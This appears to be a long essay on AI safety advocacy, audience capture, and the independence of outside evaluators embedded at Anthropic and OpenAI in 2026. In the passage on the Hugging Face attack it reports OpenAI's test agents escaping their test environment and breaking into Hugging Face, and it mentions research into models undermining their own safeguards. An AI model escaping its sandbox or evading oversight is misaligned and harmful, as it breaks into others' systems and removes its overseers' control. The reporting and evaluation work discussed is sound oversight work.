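In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo worried about how campaigning would affect the AI safety community and described two futures for it. In the first, it becomes the group that knows most about cutting-edge models. Talented young researchers join because they enjoy talking about how the models work, and when the public demands regulation, plenty of competent people are ready to make it work. In the second, it comes to resemble the environmentalist movement. It reaches more people but alienates many experts, exaggerates the dangers of existing models to win support, and assumes that anyone who isn't depressed can't be taking the problem seriously. It also blocks valuable safety research, just as environmentalists often block nuclear power.

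Ngo acknowledged that he had caricatured both futures. His evidence for the second included anecdotes about a friend in machine learning who was told they were "worse than Hitler", and about people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem. He thought that public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable, but that campaigning for a pause risked pushing the community towards the second future.

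Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, and said so in the post after a reader suggested it. The reader recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google, and slowly more cynical again after leaving. It's reasonable to wonder whether working at OpenAI similarly made its opponents look worse to Ngo, though the reader's account is only one person's memory and doesn't show that Ngo was wrong.

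One reply offered a story in which incremental work does worse than activism. The technical community makes steady progress on narrow problems but does too little too late, or even speeds up the race by drawing talented people into making models more capable. Meanwhile, activists build a broad coalition, get governments to act, and move hundreds of billions of dollars into useful research, as environmentalists did for clean technology. This story is about as plausible as Ngo's, so the replier wanted to judge specific proposals on their merits.

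Ngo answered that the reversed story was about what each group achieves, while he was also concerned with the psychology of its members. That's a fair answer, and psychology is what matters for their judgement. But his comparison can be reversed for psychology too. People who love talking about models all day may be reluctant to conclude that nobody should build the next one, and a community that admires technical skill may trust its most skilled members on political questions they know little about.

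Another reader accepted that campaigning might corrupt AI safety but guessed that it would happen too slowly to matter, since environmentalism had probably taken at least five years to develop its worst habits. The reader also thought Ngo had misunderstood why people wanted a pause. In the reader's view, people wanted one because they now expected powerful AI sooner, which left less time for technical work to succeed, and not because they had decided the work was hopeless.

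Miller has a different reason to be less worried. He argues that AI is an easier problem than climate change, because people don't need to understand the technical details to see that creating something smarter than themselves is dangerous. PauseAI's policy is also in its name, which makes it harder to distort. If he is right, campaigners can repeat their basic message without losing much accuracy. But that message doesn't specify how large the danger is or what evidence would justify ending a pause, and campaigners' judgement on those questions could still get worse.

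### What debaters come to believe

The charge against campaigners depends on people coming to believe what they argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. Organisers of such competitions randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare and are not allowed to research the topic. The researchers surveyed them just before they spoke and again after the debate.

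The debaters first estimated the probability that a factual claim favourable to one side was true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, the claim was that over 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen border-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. The debaters also estimated the chance that the side in favour would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Finally, they split a sum of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

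Because the debaters were assigned sides at random, their earlier opinions can't explain a systematic difference between the sides. Before anyone had spoken, debaters tended to believe factual claims that suited their side and to think their side had the stronger case. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the effect on donations was weak. On average, the effects were about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies.

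An hour of debate barely changed the gap, even though debaters could now list more arguments for the other side. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, but no less biased about which side was stronger. The researchers traced part of the effect to preparation, because debaters had worked harder to find arguments for their own side and apparently didn't allow for this when they judged the question. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored higher, so believing what one says may bring some reward.

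The researchers also offered some debaters a prize of €50 instead of €5 for accurate estimates, and found no clear reduction in bias. This was a weaker test than it sounds. A debater who reported a probability *q* won the prize with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the claim was true, and 1 − *q*² if it was false. If a fully accurate estimate would have been *p*, the debater's overall chance of winning was

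1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

This chance is highest when *q* equals *p*, and an error lowers it by (*q* − *p*)². Being wrong by ten percentage points therefore lowered someone's chance of winning by only one percentage point. That was worth 5 cents with the small prize and 50 cents with the large one, and the researchers paid out on only one or two randomly chosen answers. Debaters might well have tried harder if a mistake had lost them the respect of an expert whose help they needed, as Shlegeris says it would for him.

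These debaters weren't activists, and the experiment can't show how arguing for the same position for years affects someone. Campaigners also choose their side, usually because they already believe in it. Their views may therefore shift less than those of a debater who started out undecided, or they may shift more because campaigners, unlike debaters, aren't later assigned to argue the opposite side.

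Moderates also argue for a side. Someone who spends the year persuading companies to adopt AI control probably ends up too confident in it. The study therefore supports warning all advocates, but not Shlegeris's claim that radicals are worse off. Either group could hold practice debates in which members argue against their own plan. Because people become biased toward the side they are assigned, this should push their beliefs at least a little in the other direction.

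### Audience capture

Audience capture happens when a public speaker comes to say, and eventually to believe, whatever their followers reward. It resembles capture by a company, except that followers reward different views than a company would.

| | Capture by a company | Audience capture |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the reward | Executives and staff | Followers, donors and other campaigners |
| What they give | Access, jobs, friendship | Attention, donations, status |
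| What earns it | Modest requests and discretion | Alarm, certainty and loyalty |
| How the error would show | Verdicts stay lenient when the company behaves worse | Verdicts stay harsh when the company behaves better |

The last row suggests a way to look for both. If a company delays a model because of safety concerns, a radical under audience capture would dismiss the delay as publicity. A moderate captured by the company would make excuses for it if it later broke a promise. One such reaction doesn't prove capture, since some delays really are publicity and some excuses are valid. A more informative test would be to have moderates and radicals judge descriptions of what several companies had done, with the names removed, and compare those verdicts with the ones they had published.

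Audience capture should be easier for outsiders to detect, because anyone can compare campaigners' public speeches and posts over several years. But it may be harder to reverse, because a campaigner may have to admit an error to thousands of people who joined because of it, while a moderate can admit one to three engineers in a meeting.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, claims that before 2025, some of the least sensible people warning about AI risk became the most prominent, often through sensationalistic social media accounts. He says they called for extreme actions without enough evidence. This could have happened without any campaigner changing their mind, if the public paid most attention to people who were already extreme. That attention would still make the movement's public message less accurate, but teaching campaigners better habits wouldn't fix the problem. Amodei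 also runs one of the companies that many of these people want to stop, so he isn't a neutral judge of who is sensible.

### Whether moderates are lying

Radicals can answer that at least they say in public what they believe. Leahy and Gabe's 2023 essay *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* used this point to attack moderates. It claims that many people in AI safety privately think a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards human-level AI, and that there's more than a 10% chance of everyone dying if that progress doesn't stop. It also claims that they don't say so publicly because they consider a stop infeasible and fear losing influence if they ask for one. They advocate much more loudly for responsible scaling policies, in which a company publishes a rule tying further development to safeguards that match its models' dangers.

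Leahy and Gabe then argue that this misleads everyone else. They had often heard that they were a minority and that most of the AI safety community saw an acceptable way to keep building more powerful models. AI companies used this claim against them. Their fourth premise is that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They conclude that people should state their beliefs openly even if they lose influence by doing so, and that if enough people did this together, they would gain more time than any scaling policy could.

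The first premise may be false of many moderates. One commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams actually held the belief, and worried that campaigners would treat honest disagreement as dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe write that most people they challenge on this "just fumble", but readers have to take their word for it, and people also fumble when they're unsure or when someone has just accused them of lying.

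The essay accused Paul Christiano, a researcher associated with scaling policies, of "the loudest silence". A commenter pointed out that Christiano had published his view on the same forum the same day. He thought a long, well-enforced global pause would significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it, but the world wasn't. A pause in the West alone might drive development into countries with laxer rules, and could lead to faster progress later if chip production continued. He also thought that governments which shared his view of the risk should already be adopting policies that would often lead to temporary pauses. Christiano did believe something close to what Leahy and Gabe suspected, and it was worth saying publicly. But his reasons for not campaigning for a pause concerned the effects of a pause as well as his own influence.

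Other commenters objected to the word "lying". One argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it's more feasible isn't being dishonest unless they hide their preference for $20 elsewhere. This commenter thought "misleading" would often have been fairer. Another wasn't convinced by the norm of disclosure that the essay assumes when it calls violations lying. A defender of the essay complained that people were criticising its style to avoid its substance. This complaint has some merit, since a policymaker misled by omission is no better informed because nobody technically lied.

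The wage example suggests that moderates should be willing to state their real preference when someone asks. Altman did this poorly at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. A senator quoted his old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then brought up jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. Another witness pointed out that he still hadn't named his worst fear, and when pressed he said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Altman isn't a moderate, but a moderate who answered an official that vaguely would deserve much of the essay's criticism.

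Campaigners also choose what to emphasise. PauseAI's complaint about Google DeepMind's testing commitments leaves out most of what PauseAI's members fear. One participant in a discussion of PauseAI described the complaint as a compromise between raising something indisputable and explaining why anyone cares. This is no more dishonest than campaigning for a $15 minimum wage, since PauseAI also openly asks for a global pause.

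Candour doesn't guarantee good judgement either, because a campaigner under audience capture may be sincere. Candour exposes their claims to outside critics, but someone who has already taken a public position may just defend it harder, as people did in the accountability experiment.

### Soares's case for speaking plainly

In June 2025, Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people should say what they believe about the danger, loudly and often. He complained that many people, especially in Washington, were far too cowardly. By courage he meant plainly naming what one thinks is the real problem, which one can do politely and while telling a senator that he needn't agree.

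Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start wiping people out in as little as three years. The guests' caution had evidently left them with a poor idea of his views, and a blunter question would have been a better way to learn them. Speaking plainly can therefore inform the campaigner as well as the listener.

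He also cited endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of seven national security professionals he recalled approaching, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and some members of Congress praised the book privately without endorsing it. Private praise is less reliable feedback for a campaigner than a public endorsement, because a politician risks nothing by giving it, and Shlegeris warned that radicals are easily fooled by people who only claim to agree with them.

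Soares acknowledged that such evidence is hard to interpret. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a failed California AI bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill thought its failure proved Soares wrong, because it had already been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had rejected it because they mistook it for ordinary technology regulation. He acknowledged that they had both taken the failure as support for what they already believed, so it didn't favour either view. The friend was later surprised by how strong the book's endorsements were, but still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have passed.

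Soares advised readers to treat their concerns as obvious and sensible. One commenter agreed that people should speak without shame but rejected the book's thesis, and suggested that people work out which claims they can confidently defend, such as that society should do more about a real threat. Another found it annoying when people treat contentious claims as obvious, because listeners then feel less free to ask why they should believe them. Soares answered that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. A campaigner who follows both pieces of advice would state the belief plainly and then invite objections, though this is harder in a television interview than in a private conversation.

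In the same exchange, Soares himself made too broad a claim. He wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the danger was really small. One reader named a well-known sceptic who, as far as the reader remembered, had put the risk at about 1%, and another had met educated sceptics who put it at 1% or lower. Soares replied that he had allowed for exceptions. As with Yudkowsky, a campaigner made the mistake, but informed readers challenged it.

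### What PauseAI's members said

Two members of PauseAI answered Shlegeris in the comments under his essay. One of them, Miller, quoted the remark that LessWrong's new activists had paid little attention to the dangers of activism, and replied only that he had "thought about this a lot". This is evidence that at least one organiser takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that he has solved it, because he didn't say what he had concluded.

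The other was the volunteer with a background in machine learning, who had given up his career for the work. He didn't recognise himself or most of the activists he knew in Shlegeris's description. Shlegeris had written that radicals tend to picture AI companies as "faceless bogeymen". The volunteer said he couldn't think of them that way. Another commenter had called the description a strawman and guessed that most thoughtful radicals see the companies much as Shlegeris does. The volunteer thought this was probably right, especially if one gave more weight to the thoughtful ones. He conceded quite a lot with that qualification, because the charge is about what campaigning does to people in general, and a volunteer who reads long forum posts by his critics is probably more careful than most.

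He also granted that some activists see the companies as faceless, and that some, including thoughtful ones, are angrier than he is. He considered it sane for activists to share some anger that company staff expose everyone else, without consent, to risks the staff are willing to take. He thought this helped both activists' emotional health and their chances of influencing the public. Anger might also keep a campaigner from excusing too much. But sharing anger is an obvious way for a group to reward its members for harsh verdicts, and he didn't explain how PauseAI would notice if the anger went too far.

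A commenter who agreed with Shlegeris was more hopeful, arguing that campaigners should be able to win by telling the whole truth because the arguments for taking AI risk seriously are unusually strong compared with those in most political debates. The commenter still saw some merit in the decade-old complaint that LessWrong cared too much about pure reasoning to achieve anything, but added that misleading statements would risk turning AI into an ordinary political issue, on which governments would act too slowly. The volunteer found this insightful. The argument gives campaigners a selfish reason to be accurate, although it wouldn't restrain anyone who had become certain of something false.

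The volunteer's trouble getting company staff to talk with him supports Shlegeris's point about informed listeners, but campaigners can't fix that problem alone. When a PauseAI volunteer writes to Google DeepMind about its testing commitments and gets no substantive answer, the volunteer loses a chance to learn which parts of the complaint are wrong.

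## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with some of an employee's access. They can learn much that a company like Google DeepMind won't tell a PauseAI volunteer. Their work is a good test of both arguments about moderates because they have very close contact with the company and very well-informed listeners. If contact makes people lenient, their reports should be unusually mild. If informed listeners correct people's mistakes, the reports should be more accurate than what outsiders can work out from public sources. Both could happen at once, and how much the public sees of either depends on the terms that evaluators accept.

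### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and, according to Reuters, said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow, with "employee-like access" for its evaluators. A few days later, OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

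Evaluators had been working under much tighter conditions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test its Astra model before release, but got four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* pointed out that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted.

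An evaluator with an employee's access could do much more. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Anthropic's plan as letting evaluators observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Someone working inside the company might learn what executives did when safety staff objected to a model, which even careful testing of the finished model can't reveal.

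Neither promise is legally binding. Both companies also signed the White House accord in late September, which encourages them to work with an external auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

### Who pays

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, although CNBC (2026) quotes it as saying that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic and Accenture had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, and Accenture promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in companies. According to NPR, the two firms' press releases about the evaluation didn't address the possible conflict of interest.

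The Gujarat audits went wrong even though the auditors had no sales partnership with the plants that paid them. Accenture is large enough to easily survive losing one evaluation contract. But a damning report on Anthropic would embarrass the Accenture staff who recommend Anthropic's products to clients, and they might well say so to their colleagues at Faculty.

Evaluators have objected publicly to ties like these. According to Tom's Guide, a group of them argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. The minimum conditions that evaluators issued in September, which more than 200 researchers have signed, also include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's own criteria are close to these. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says evaluators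 shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets those criteria depends on how much its partnership with Anthropic is worth.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment from OpenAI, and METR can also afford to refuse fees. CNBC reported that METR raised commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But METR has disclosed that its free access to models and its work on unreleased ones give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluations would change this.

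California's governor recently signed two bills on checking AI companies' work. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which would do the checking, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom proposed such organisations, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on the companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". A registry would help prevent this only if companies also had to let in evaluators they hadn't picked.

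### Who chooses the evaluators and their interviewees

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. The team will ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for things like deception and manipulation.

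Goodfire, by contrast, studies what happens inside a model during training and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but that doesn't make it a check on OpenAI.

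OpenAI picked all four organisations, and it must also approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can screen staff for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for turning someone away, but OpenAI could also easily use them to exclude a harsh critic. An evaluator who expects to need approval again next year therefore has a reason to avoid harsh criticism.

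Hardly any of the terms deal with friendships between evaluators and company staff. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. That is probably the best an evaluator can do, because the field consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who used to work on nuclear plants, told NPR that people with the right expertise will almost inevitably have crossed paths with those they assess. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period might discourage evaluators from seeking jobs at the company, but it won't weaken existing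 friendships.

OpenAI will also decide which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about the leadership would therefore have to assume that the leadership will hear of it. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to people not on the approved list and can ask it to confirm things they learn informally. This helps when an evaluator already knows whom to ask for, but does much less for an employee who wants to tell an evaluator something in confidence.

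Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which began in October, is much more open. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This is a good safeguard against silence, but it could also be the term most likely to produce friendships, because the six evaluators have Anthropic laptops and desks and everyone treats them as colleagues. If METR rotated the evaluators to prevent this, it would lose some of what they had learned about the company.

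### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote in a post, reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He added that talking to METR was his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

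OpenAI disputes this. In a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their public letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company was not more specific.

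Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the two accounts don't contradict each other as much as they seem to. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI considered secret, he may have thought he was doing his job while OpenAI thought he was breaking a rule. Korbak also suspects that OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Nothing that either side has published settles whether he is right about that.

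The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong have a reason to tell outsiders less than the rules allow. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but such fear would be a natural reaction to three unexplained dismissals. The protection from retaliation that evaluators want should therefore also cover the employees who talk to them.

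Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR the following month, but acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

### What the evaluators can see

The agreements differ more in access than in anything else.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
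|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Systems and data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI authorises | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
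| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | A report that leaves out results on internal-only models |

METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close to what Amodei promised, since a typical employee doesn't see everything either. The access at OpenAI falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. A safety objection that a manager dismissed would most likely be found there, if anywhere.

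The four organisations will study models, training runs, monitoring and tests. As thezvi observed in late November, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if OpenAI hides nothing, an evaluator could therefore write a completely honest report without examining the leadership's conduct. The contract distorts the choice of topic in the same way that an evaluator's dependence on a company can.

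Nathan Calvin of Encode thought METR's task at OpenAI was extremely narrow, but that the agreements were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step. OpenAI says that it expects to deepen them and that the industry has no standards yet for such work. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, was harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators examine. The objection also applies, with less force, to Anthropic, which wrote the list of what METR can't see.

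As a partial remedy, Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to agree. Every evaluator should probably insist on this term, since it doesn't require a company to reveal any secrets.

### The dispute over editorial control

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. The companies worried that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. One of the two people said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and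 stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both measures might protect secrets, but they would make the evaluators worse at their job. Few employees would criticise their managers with a minder in the room. Evaluators who know only one company would find it hard to notice when they start accepting things they would object to elsewhere.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Neither company fully denied the story, and one of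 Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks had changed by 8 October. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

A week later, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider promoting it after its current review.

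The tiers make some sense as a way to build trust, but they also give a new evaluator a reason to please Anthropic. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish a critical review, and Anthropic will then decide whether SecureBio deserves more access. Even if Anthropic decides fairly, an evaluator that wants more access would be wise to choose its words carefully, and readers could not tell whether it had done so.

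Under OpenAI's rules, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This helps keep gossip and employees' mistakes out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way, such as how a decision was made. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers won't learn what was withheld.

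The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because outsiders have no other way to learn about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found something alarming, some people with authority over OpenAI would hear about it, but everyone else would have to trust that they acted on it.

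### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood investigate, before either company had promised embedded evaluators. METR took no payment for the work.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. The gaps may have been a mistake, since OpenAI was dealing with a crisis. Noticing them still required knowing what complete data would look like, and the investigators were able to come back. A reviewer whose access ended after two days would have had to rely on the incomplete transcripts.

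Even six days were too few for three people to read the material. They acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Mother Jones concluded that the study wasn't exactly complete. That seems fair, but more access wouldn't have fixed this without more people to use it. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees to cover several companies.

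METR and Redwood published the report on 26 August. It covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Korbak credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

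The changes to emphasis and tone may have softened the report, or some may have been improvements, as Shlegeris would expect from informed listeners. Readers would have to compare the drafts to find out. METR and Redwood could help by publishing a list of the main changes and who asked for them.

The investigators also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their drafting, editing and redacting. Protecting future investigations, their own and others', is a respectable motive, which may make it harder to resist than a fee. It also persists, because there will always be another incident to investigate. But the public knows about this motive only because the investigators disclosed it, and people who had been thoroughly captured would probably not have mentioned it.

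### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

METR has examined Anthropic more than once, so its reviews can be checked for softening over time. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February, on the dangers of AI that does AI research, and said it didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One fault it found was that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk.

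METR then had much closer contact with Anthropic. For eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, its staff studied the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration.

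METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report at the same time. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody without inside access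 could have made that criticism. It also suggests that METR's staff hadn't become reluctant to embarrass Anthropic, at least on a technical point two weeks before the company's shares went on sale.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If speed is the danger, not helping other developers go faster is a good reason to redact, but it also protects Anthropic's business.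 METR can't tell the public how much of the redacted material that reason really covers without revealing some of it.

McCandlish described the project as separate from the embedded evaluators, so it doesn't yet test the narrower redaction rules that METR obtained in October. METR's first report under those rules should be much more informative about them.

The findings mostly support Shlegeris. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Contact with well-informed people and their data changed the evaluators' minds and left them more worried. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, went further than the review of the August report, saying publicly that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its responsible scaling policy's threshold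 for "dramatic acceleration".

It's less clear that the evaluators resisted Anthropic's outlook. McCandlish wrote that many of their conclusions matched his own, and Anthropic had been telling investors that each Claude helps to build the next. So METR moved towards what the company already believed, perhaps because the company was right, but we would expect the same movement if the feedback argument were correct. The complaint about the public report is better evidence of independence, because Anthropic had nothing to gain from it.

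The blogger wasn't surprised by the acceleration. He said he had already made major changes to his views because people inside the companies had been warning that the situation was grim, and he wondered why METR hadn't believed them. He wrote this after the results came out, when it was easy to say. But if he did reach the same conclusion without access to Anthropic, then access mainly helped people who were unwilling to take the company's word for it. An official deciding whether to regulate Anthropic ought to be equally unwilling, and would learn more from METR's eleven weeks of access than from the blogger's correct guess.

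## The track records of both sides

A blogger with no access to Anthropic correctly expected AI research to speed up. Moderates and radicals both cite correct guesses like this as evidence of good judgement, but they cite each other's mistakes even more often.

### What a mistake can show

A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain isn't wrong if it rains, because it should rain on a quarter of such days. Someone else may predict the right day by copying a confident friend, a bad method that happened to work. A policy can fail even if its designers reasoned carefully, for instance because a government they relied on lost interest.

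Shlegeris's argument is about how carefully people think, so the most relevant mistakes are those a careful person could have caught at the time. A wrong forecast is weaker evidence of careless thinking, and a failed policy is usually weaker still, because its success depends so much on what other people do.

Critics also choose which mistakes to mention. Suppose 50 moderates each made ten predictions and got nine right. Their critics could still list 50 failures. When Yudkowsky cited two old reports against moderates in the comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, another commenter said it was dangerous to defend a broad worldview with a few anecdotes, especially if the descriptions were sneering and misleading. The same caution applies to collecting radicals' errors. A fair comparison would gather both sides' predictions before anyone knew the outcomes.

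### Bio anchors and the 5% estimate

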